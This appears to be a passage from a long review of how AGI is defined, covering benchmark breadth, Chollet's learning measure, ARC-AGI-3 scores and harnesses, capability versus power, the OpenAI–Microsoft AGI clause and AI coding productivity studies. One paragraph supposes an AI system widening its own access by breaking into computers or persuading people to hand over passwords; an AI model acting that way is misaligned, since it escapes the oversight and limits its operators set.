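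Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile even when the task distribution is fixed. He calls a group of tasks a cliff set if the system fails them and a small shift in the distribution can give them weight. To construct such a shift, he replaces a fraction η of the existing mix with one task the system fails, so failures now carry at least η of the weight. The two mixes differ by at most η in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the weights they give to any one group of tasks. If η is larger than δ, the allowed share of failures, the system no longer satisfies the breadth axiom.

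The theorem doesn't support his conclusion that "arbitrarily small" changes can destroy AGI. If the standard allows 10 per cent of failures, his construction has to replace more than 10 per cent of the tasks. A system that performs better than the standard requires also has a safety margin. If it currently fails 2 per cent of tasks by weight, it will satisfy the breadth axiom until failures rise by more than 8 percentage points. Only a system already at its limit can lose the property through an arbitrarily small shift. Small shifts do matter when the standard is strict, however. If users can tolerate only one failure in a thousand, replacing 0.2 per cent of the tasks is enough, and a company's support chatbot could face a shift of that size the week the company launches an unfamiliar product.

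His theorem on robustness has a similar fault. He states that a system fails the robustness axiom if any permitted change to the tasks lowers its score too far, but the proof works only when the standard allows no failures.

Testing cannot fully reveal a cliff set either. If the system always fails a task that makes up 1 per cent of the work, an evaluator who samples 100 tasks at random has about a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A larger sample reduces this risk, but it still cannot include new tasks that people will start to set only after the test.

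Majumdar's last main result uses Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which states that no program can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has some given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Majumdar infers that no program can certify AGI infallibly, whether in itself or in another system, and that plans for self-improving AI which rely on such certification are "ill-posed". The result still allows tests with a known error rate, which engineers rely on for bridges and drugs. Rice's theorem also applies to programs that may run for ever, whereas Majumdar's definition includes a budget. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, an examiner can in principle run the system on every task.

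The theorems therefore bear on how people state claims about AGI more than on what any real system can do. They also apply to humans, since every person fails at something. A property can depend on a choice of conditions and still be meaningful. A car's fuel consumption, for example, depends on how much of the driving is in towns, so regulators publish figures for a standard mix of driving. Majumdar calls it a "category error" to forecast when AGI will arrive without naming a task distribution, and nobody could check such a forecast. A forecast of when a system will score 100 per cent on Hendrycks's ten domains avoids this problem because it specifies the tasks. Majumdar also allows a claim to cover a stated range of distributions, and a system that passed under every weighting that economists and psychologists seriously defend would have a strong claim to be general.

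### Intelligence as learning

Others respond to the problems with task lists by abandoning them altogether. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at known tasks is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it as much as they like by writing their own knowledge into a program or training it on more examples. Skill gained this way is little evidence of how the system would cope with something its developers had not prepared it for.

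People find it hard to accept that a program can play chess well without being intelligent, because skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person. A person has to learn chess, using abilities that would have served for many other things, whereas a program may have got its skill from programmers who understood the game. When critics refuse to call such a program intelligent, their opponents often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Chollet replies that the intelligence was in the researchers who created the program, which is a product of that intelligence.

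The disagreement is older than the term AGI. In 1968 Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence in humans. Chollet contrasts this with a definition based on John McCarthy's work, in which machines do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for.

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a scope of tasks, taking account of priors, experience and generalisation difficulty. The scope is the set of tasks the measurement covers. Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, such as rules a programmer wrote into it. Experience is the practice or data it gets afterwards. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how much the test situations differ from those the system has already met. A system is more intelligent if it reaches a high level of skill on difficult tasks from few priors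 and little experience.

Two programs might play chess equally well even though one began with a library of openings compiled by grandmasters and practised on ten million games, while the other began with only the rules and practised on a hundred. Both would get the same mark for chess on a breadth test, but Chollet would consider the second far more intelligent. He accepts that measuring skill is appropriate when people only want a system to do the task as specified, such as when they want a chess opponent. He thinks it fails when they need the system to handle changes its creators did not plan for.

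In a related definition, Pei Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Its resources are insufficient because it has limited processing power and new problems can arrive at any moment, and its knowledge is insufficient because those problems may be of a kind it has never met. A program that sorts names by a complete, fixed procedure isn't intelligent on this definition, however fast it is, because it always has everything it needs. AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, doesn't qualify either, because it has unlimited computing power. Chollet measures how little experience a system needs, whereas Wang includes the shortage of knowledge and resources in the definition of intelligence.

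Majumdar's objection also applies to the learning position. He cites the "no free lunch" result, which shows that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible relation between inputs and outputs, with each given the same weight. A method that looks for simple patterns does better on orderly problems but loses the same amount on disorderly ones. A system can therefore learn efficiently only relative to some set of problems. Chollet includes this set in his definition as the scope, but somebody still has to decide what goes into it.

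### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further than Chollet and drop the word "general". The group, which includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that human intelligence is specialised. Evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as walking, seeing and planning. Chess feels harder than these tasks but is easier to program. The group gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. Programs on ordinary computers now play much better than he does, so he is good at chess only compared with other people. Some animals also far outdo humans at certain tasks, such as echolocation.

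They propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with this intelligence could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It would be measured by how quickly it learns new skills. It would not need every skill at once, which matters because they think limited resources force a choice between tasks. They expect that an AI built both to predict how proteins fold and to fold laundry would be worse at the protein task than a system designed for it, such as DeepMind's AlphaFold.

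Goldfeder and colleagues allow that the combined system might match the specialist if it had separate internal parts for the two jobs. This exception makes their claim difficult to test, because if a broad system did beat the specialists, they could say that it was specialised inside. Their case for specialisation also does not count strongly against Legg and Hutter's definition. They call that definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment, but the weight it gives to environments shrinks so quickly as they become more complex that a finite number of them account for nearly all the score.

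Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to the claim that humans are not general, and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the objection is that the claim rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in all computable environments, which nobody claims humans have. Hassabis and Musk hold that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough time, memory or attention, and that in practice they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On their account, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

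Each side uses a standard that makes the word "general" nearly useless. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop can also compute anything computable, and nobody thinks a laptop is generally intelligent. If generality instead required handling a large share of all possible problems, no person or machine could ever have it. People usually use the word to compare systems, as Goertzel did when he said that some real intelligences are more general than others. The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since both must admit that a person differs from a laptop in how much the person can learn from limited time and data.

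Superhuman adaptable intelligence also depends on a choice of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues limit it to tasks with "utility". They leave the meaning of utility to other work, saying that it makes little difference to their argument, but it would affect any measurement. If one system learned languages in an hour and manual skills in a year, and another did the reverse, their ranking would depend on the weight given to each kind of task, just as it did for Alder and Birch. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks. But "any task humans can do" is no smaller a set, even if an evaluator measures how long a system takes to learn each task instead of its final skill.

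### A test of learning

Chollet's 2019 paper included a test of the ability to learn, made up of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition that grew out of the test, records that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the first version's private puzzles. For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. AI systems eventually caught up on both. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5 per cent on the first version and 90.4 per cent on the second in July 2026.

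ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, and explains the scoring. If a human needs h actions to complete a level and the AI needs a, the score for the level is

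$$\min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try moves at random until something works. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so a model can reason for any length of time without lowering its score.

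At launch, h came from the second-best of ten people playing the game for the first time, so most people score well below 100 per cent even on games they finish. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. The common claim that humans solve 100 per cent of the games is about finishing them, so it isn't directly comparable with an AI's score.

The best score at launch was 0.37 per cent, or 0.50 per cent after ARC Prize revised its figures in April. The results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, by the commentator Alberto. The figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder. The figures for Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

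| Model | Official conditions | With its provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize had expected that AI systems, even after learning to finish the games, would still need many more actions than people. With its provider's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra has met the efficiency condition within these games.

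Some of that efficiency may come from training on similar games. Chollet's definition takes account of everything a system brings to a task, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions within a game. A company could train a model on thousands of similar games so that it needs few actions to learn a new one. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and reports the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning considers this consistent with training on that genre of game, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came later still. Human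 players also bring years of experience to a new game, so a complete comparison would have to count that too.

ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and when it launched ARC-AGI-3 it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It explains that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. That is reasonable, but it is an argument about breadth. Chollet wrote in 2019 that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. Once a system learns new games as efficiently as people do, whether it has general intelligence depends on how many other kinds of things it can learn. A supporter of the learning position then has to choose and weight those kinds, just as a supporter of the breadth position has to choose and weight skills.

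### Where the system ends

Astra's two scores come from the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses a history that would otherwise exceed the model's context window.

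OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had drawn attention to the difference in July. It explains that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of the history when it grew too long. The model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. With both settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind in its own runs of Astra.

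Astra's score depended more on whether its reasoning was kept than on how much it reasoned. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that harness, which is still a large improvement in a short time.

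ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. It prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because every model gets the same conditions, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers remembered why they had made their last move. A person who forgot their reasoning after every action and had only brief notes would also play badly, even if they could learn games under normal conditions.

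Other additions give a model tools that the human testers did not have. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict patrols. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent in its harness, compared with its official score of 30.16 per cent. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but if independent testers confirmed it under comparable conditions, much of the apparent difference between Opus 5 and Astra would come from the software around them.

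An evaluator therefore has to say which parts belong to the system before asking whether it is AGI. Chollet's reply to OpenAI, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, suggests a workable rule. He accepts general settings that are open to every customer and were not developed for the test, as long as the settings and cost are reported with the results. He rejects harnesses built to solve the test or containing knowledge of its format. Under this rule, memory that a model uses for every job is part of the system, but a strategy that an engineer wrote for a particular game is not. In an experiment with Duke University that The Decoder describes, a hand-made harness took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1 per cent on a game the harness's builders knew, but the model scored 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

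## Capability and power: defining AGI by its effects

A harness that raises a model's score on a game doesn't give the model any influence outside the game. Some critics say the breadth position confuses capability with power. This criticism covers two different mistakes.

One mistake is to predict a model's economic effects from its test scores. For example, someone might read that a model has outscored most lawyers on a legal exam and conclude that law firms will soon need fewer lawyers. Before that could happen, a company would have to build a product around the model, firms would have to buy it and reorganise their work, and courts and insurers would have to accept the results. The exam score is very little evidence about any of these steps.

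Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which can be mistaken for the size of a system's effects. A trading program with a billion dollars moves prices more than the same program with a thousand, but it is no more intelligent. Legg and Hutter's formula mostly avoids this mistake, because every agent in a given environment has the same actions to choose from, so a higher reward has to come from better choices. But the formula ignores how much computation an agent uses, so a chess program that plays better only because it runs on faster hardware gets a higher score. People can reasonably disagree about whether the hardware has made it more intelligent or only more powerful.

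### Narayanan and Kapoor on power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the distinction furthest. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that talk of "superintelligence" muddles people's reasoning about advanced AI. They propose "unpacking intelligence into distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025), and think power is what matters for AI's impact. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who act with its help. A chess engine easily beats Magnus Carlsen, but it would not have the same advantage if Carlsen could use the engine too. They therefore expect people to keep working and to spend a growing share of their jobs directing and controlling AI.

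In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify the environment. On their account, capability belongs to the AI system, while power depends on how people design the setting it operates in. They apply this distinction to the "powerful AI" described by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels are capabilities. Ordering materials, directing experiments and giving instructions to people are forms of power, because a system can do them only if somebody lets it. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people can keep AI as a tool, however capable it becomes, by letting it operate only with oversight. They expect businesses to have strong reasons of their own to do this, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

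Capability and power are harder to separate than this suggests. In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that a much more competent successor to OpenAI's o3 model would be superhuman at chess, because it could download and run a chess engine. It would have that capability only while it had an internet connection, which is part of the setting that people design. Some capabilities also bring power. A system that could break into other computers, or persuade their owners to hand over passwords, could widen its own access whatever its designers had intended. Narayanan and Kapoor answer several versions of this objection, including superhuman persuasion, in the longer essay. Their distinction holds up well enough for most tasks. Getting better at chemistry, for example, does not give a system control of a factory.

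### Whether a threshold tells anyone what to do

Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion left no doubt that the scientists had succeeded, and the bomb soon changed the war and world politics. They expect that no level of AI capability would stand out from the levels just below it, and that not much would happen on the day a system reached AGI.

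*AI as Normal Technology* predicts a delay because inventions take time to spread. In slides on the paper, Narayanan separates four stages: the invention of methods and capabilities, the development of products built on them, early adoption, and the later adaptation of people's habits. A large language model belongs to the first stage and an AI code editor to the second. He points out that evaluating a model doesn't show whether the products are useful. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent a year, but it transformed society because it continued for so long.

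Kapoor and Narayanan say that AGI is not "actionable", meaning that if a company announced it had built AGI, employers would not learn from the announcement how many people to hire, and governments would not learn what to regulate. They don't think a better definition would help. Definitions based on how a system works inside are hard to apply because researchers cannot easily observe whether the system understands anything. Definitions based on test results encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful.

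Definitions of AGI based on its effects come closest to the paper's concerns. The paper calls OpenAI's charter definition "potentially very useful" because a system that outperformed humans at most economically valuable work would obviously matter. But it says that this definition describes the state of the world rather than an AI system, and that testing for it in a laboratory would be a category error. For example, whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people.

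The example is weaker than it looks, because human researchers also need permission to experiment on people, and an evaluator could compare the system with them under the same permissions. Kapoor and Narayanan argue more convincingly that nobody can imitate a messy real job well enough, so only deployment shows how a system would do in it. That argument depends on the quality of present tests, and better tests could weaken it.

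People can act on some capability thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however it is defined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore adopted frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a specific dangerous capability, whether or not the model is general. These thresholds are useful because each concerns one kind of harm and the company decides beforehand how it will respond. The label AGI specifies neither a harm nor a response, so Kapoor and Narayanan seem right about the label. They are less sure of the broader claim in their subtitle, that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They allow that AI might come to improve its own successors without limit, and they want early warning of this, though they say definitions of AGI would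 not provide it.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft once had to define AGI for a contract. Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI created AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) describes the clause's definition in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, the total due to its earliest investors.

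Accountants already know how to measure profit, and a developer cannot raise it by training a model on the test questions. But profit depends on the price of chips, on taxes and on what competitors charge, so a price war could delay passing a profit test for years while the models kept improving. A company could also pass the test with a single narrow product, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues rejected profit as a criterion. If the systems only had to be *able* to generate the profit, somebody still had to forecast their earnings, and Microsoft and OpenAI had opposite interests in the forecast.

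OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 and cover models developed after AGI, but OpenAI's duty to share revenue would still end when the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. The companies did not say in the announcement what test the panel should apply.

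Six months later the companies dropped the clause altogether. Under the terms OpenAI published on 27 April 2026, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*, citing The Information, puts the cap at $38 billion. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity for certainty and no longer had to worry that OpenAI would trigger the clause.

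Two calendar dates and a sum of money have replaced the definition of AGI in the deal between OpenAI and Microsoft. This is some evidence that the definition was unworkable, since both companies could afford good lawyers and had billions of dollars at stake. But it isn't strong evidence, because the clause was one part of a larger bargain. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate reason for renegotiating was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service. Even if the AGI trigger had been perfectly clear, Microsoft might have wanted to remove it if it expected OpenAI to reach it.

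### Writing code and shipping it

Software development provides some of the best evidence of how much AI's capabilities and effects differ. Programmers adopted AI tools early, and the systems that store their code record each step between writing a line and releasing a product.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. Its matched event study tracks developers before and after they adopt a tool and compares them with similar developers who did not. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved batches of changes), rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 per cent once developers also had agents that work interactively, and by 180 per cent with agents that work on their own. MIT Sloan reports how much of this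 increase remained at later steps in software production.

| Step | Increase among developers using AI |
|---|---|
| Coding activity | Up to 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |
| App downloads and user reviews | No corresponding rise |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links, the human steps that hold up everything else. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A standard formula for output with an elasticity of 0.25, giving the two inputs equal weight, is

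$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here A is the work done by AI, H is the work done by people, and Y is output. If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. If A then rises by 180 per cent to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises only to 1.24. However large A becomes, Y stays below 1.26. If AI could replace people perfectly, output would be the plain average of the two inputs and would rise to 1.9. The equal weights are invented, so the exact numbers don't matter, but the example shows how a very large gain at one step can add little to output when people still have to do the other steps.

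Downloads are an imperfect measure of effect. People have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from an older one without raising total downloads. New tools may also need longer to show results.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one company over a longer period. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured as the number of pull requests merged per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The firm paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer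 started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

The firm nearly doubled its output in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. The announcement made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, kept rising with practice, and doubled only after roughly nine months. The gain was larger in newer parts of the firm's code and barely present in the oldest parts. Employees with the same tools therefore got very different results depending on how long they had used them and what they were working on, and nobody could have predicted those differences from a model's test scores.

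The extra code also needed review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Quality did not visibly fall, since the share of changes the firm later reversed and the number of later fixes both stayed flat. But the headline count of merged pull requests does not reflect this shift in who checks the code.

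Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues don't claim to know the exact size of its effect. They regard the firm as an unusually favourable case and its gains as closer to an upper limit than an average. Even so, the firm's pull requests doubled in ten months, far less time than the decades that Kapoor and Narayanan expect. However, doubling the pull requests at one willing firm is a much smaller change than transforming an economy.

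The effects are harder to see across the economy. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37 per cent of firms reported that AI had some effect on their earnings. The figure depends on what managers can detect, and a modest saving in one department could easily go unnoticed in a large company's accounts.

A defender of the breadth position can accept all these numbers and interpret them differently. If human review and planning hold back releases, the reason may be that AI is good at writing code and worse at the rest of the job. A system that could also review, plan, test and sell would remove those bottlenecks. On this reading, the missing releases are evidence that current systems lack breadth, not that capability has been confused with power. The spread of automated review at He's firm gives this some support. But lack of breadth cannot be the whole explanation, because customers' attention,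 the law and a firm's willingness to reorganise would limit the effects even of a system that could do every task at the firm.

### One system, two verdicts

Those outside limits create a problem for defining AGI by its effects. Suppose a system counts as AGI when it does half of all paid work, measured by wages, and two countries adopt the same system. One lets it do jobs that account for 60 per cent of wages. The other requires a human doctor, lawyer or teacher to do much of that work, so the system's share stops at 35 per cent. The system would be AGI in the first country but not in the second. Morris and colleagues avoided this kind of result by disregarding deployment.

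Majumdar showed that breadth definitions also give different verdicts, depending on the choice of tasks. But an evaluator can publish the tasks and their weights in advance, then test a system before anybody uses it. With a definition by effects, the evaluator has to wait for the effects. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and say that people can determine only in retrospect whether a system was AGI. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, somebody waiting for output to double would have waited ten months after the company set its target. Such a definition is useful to historians but not to a regulator who has to decide whether a company may release a system.

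A definition based on economic effects could also miss the systems that governments most want to know about, because a system that its developer kept secret would have little effect on the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints might keep a system from becoming widely available until long after it reached AGI-level performance inside the organisation that built it.

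Supporters of the power position can answer part of this by counting the changes a system is in a position to make, as well as those it has made. An inspector could then assess a system before it acts by listing the accounts it can draw on, the machines it can operate and the decisions that take effect without a person's approval. This list is worth inspecting, but it describes an installation rather than a model, so two copies of the same model would get different results if one ran a power station and the other answered questions about recipes. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, unlike most definitions of AGI, explicitly depends on deployment.

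### Power without generality

Defining AGI by effects alone would also include narrow systems. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes how existing AI systems shape people's lives. Search engines select which parts of human knowledge people see. Content moderation systems determine which posts stay up. Credit scoring models determine who counts as financially trustworthy, which affects who can buy a house or start a business. These systems limit people's choices, so they can act as decision-makers in practice even where a human formally has the last word.

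A credit scoring model cannot write a letter or play noughts and crosses. It gets its power from the banks that rely on it. If they all stopped using it, it would have no influence over anybody, but it would still predict who repays a loan just as well as before.

A defender of the power position could exclude the credit model by requiring a system both to have wide effects and to be capable across many tasks. But the model would then be excluded for its lack of breadth, so every question about which tasks to choose and how to weight them would return. The requirement of wide effects would affect only when and where an already general system was called AGI.

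## Stability: defining AGI by abilities that last

A breadth test measures what a system can do on the day of the test. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a model that solves 70 per cent of a set of reasoning problems one day and, in a new session the next day, only 30 per cent of similar ones. A single test on the first day would give only the 70 per cent score. An employer who hires someone after a good interview expects them to still have the same skills a month later, and Reynolds thinks we should expect the same of general intelligence.

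Reynolds, replying to Hendrycks and colleagues, objects that their ten-domain score relies on one-time testing and gives all ten domains equal weight. A system that scores zero on speed loses ten points, and so does one that scores zero on long-term storage. But the slow system can still learn and reason if it has time, while the one without storage can never build on its experience. Reynolds holds that general intelligence consists of a broad set of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them together when conditions change.

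### Abilities that hold together

Reynolds takes this idea from the philosopher Richard Boyd's work on "homeostatic property clusters". Homeostasis is self-regulation, as when a body keeps its temperature steady. A homeostatic property cluster is a set of properties that tend to occur together because of some causal mechanism. Biological species are the standard example. Foxes resemble one another in shape, genes and behaviour because they interbreed, share ancestors and have adapted to similar surroundings. A fox with an unusual mutation is still a fox, and hybrids show that the boundaries of a species can be vague.

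Human mental abilities cluster too, and Reynolds points out that the theory behind the ten domains describes this pattern without explaining it. He suggests that mechanisms such as memory consolidation and deliberate control of attention hold the abilities together. Someone under stress who can't keep much in mind may concentrate on the essentials and rely on long-held knowledge for the rest. Reynolds wants evidence that an AI system can compensate in a similar way.

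The comparison with species supports Reynolds only up to a point. Interbreeding and shared ancestry keep traits together across a population, so a dog that loses a leg is still a dog. Reynolds accepts that clusters exist both within individuals and across populations, but evaluates the individual system. If a system loses one ability and cannot compensate, the biology gives no particular reason to deny that it is intelligent.

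A language model also keeps its abilities together very effectively, because its weights stay the same after training. This makes Reynolds's opening example puzzling, because a model with fixed weights should do equally well in two fresh sessions, apart from chance, however long the gap between them. A drop from 70 to 30 per cent would suggest that something in the first session had helped, such as worked examples earlier in the conversation.

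One of Reynolds's predictions has the same problem. He expects performance on new reasoning problems to drop more after 72 hours in models that retain little of what they learn than in models that retain a lot. If it doesn't, he says, his account of how memory supports reasoning is wrong. But a model with fixed weights retains nothing between sessions, and its performance probably wouldn't drop. The mechanisms Reynolds cares about matter more in a system that keeps learning, because new training can damage old skills.

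### What the new weights do

To replace equal weights, Reynolds combines two sources. One is each ability's g-loading, which measures how strongly people's scores on that ability go along with their general level across all the tests. The other is a judgement about which abilities the others depend on. The weight of domain *i* is

$$w_i = \lambda\,\tilde{g}_i + (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{s}_i$$

where the g term is the domain's share of the loadings, the s term is its share of the dependence judgements, and λ lies between 0.6 and 0.9. His illustrative weights are 14 per cent for reasoning, 13 each for knowledge and mathematics, 12 each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8 each for vision and hearing, 7 each for long-term storage and retrieval, and 6 for speed.

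Long-term storage therefore has less weight than hearing, and less than it had under equal weights. The table applies both sets of weights to two invented systems and to the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published.

| System | Equal weights | Reynolds's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect except for having no long-term storage | 90 | 93 |
| Perfect except for having no speed | 90 | 94 |
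| GPT-4 (2023) | 27 | 30 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 57 | 64 |

Reynolds complained that equal weights give too high a score to systems that retain nothing, but his own weights score them even higher. GPT-5 gains seven points under his weights, although it scored zero for storage. His weights do rank the slow system above the forgetful one, as he thinks they should, but only by one point.

This is partly because the psychological theory treats storage and retrieval as one ability, and Reynolds splits its weight between them. A deeper reason is that g-loadings describe differences among people, and nearly everyone can form long-term memories. Similarly, having a heart doesn't correlate with exam results, because every candidate has one. Reynolds acknowledges that the loadings are correlations and may not show what would happen if an ability were missing. He wants researchers to disable one ability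 at a time in AI systems and measure how much the others decline. Such experiments might well give storage a much larger weight.

His complaint still stands even though these particular weights fail, but no other weights could fully resolve it. A weighted average always lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. To bring the forgetful system below 50 points, storage would have to count for more than half the total, and then a system with perfect storage and no other ability would score more than 50. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem at the threshold for AGI by requiring full marks in every domain, but it remains for scores below the threshold.

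### Three measures of lasting ability

Reynolds's answer to one-time testing is more successful. He proposes three indices, each from 0 to 1, that an evaluator can calculate without seeing inside the system.

The profile stability index measures whether a system's strengths and weaknesses keep the same pattern when conditions change. An evaluator tests the system in all ten domains, then retests it under different conditions. The changes include waiting up to a week, cutting the context to a tenth of its length, turning off search tools and rewording the questions. The index is (1 + r)/2, where r is an average of the correlations between the original ten scores and each new set.

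Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that a system retains. The evaluator teaches the system a set of facts and procedures, tests it immediately, and tests it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. If the system scores 80 per cent at first and then 80, 60 and 40, it has kept 100, 75 and 50 per cent of what it learned, so its index is 0.75. Reynolds suggests that people might keep about 85 per cent after a day and 70 per cent after a week, depending on the material. The ten-domain test partly measures durable learning, since it checks whether a model can recall yesterday's conversation.

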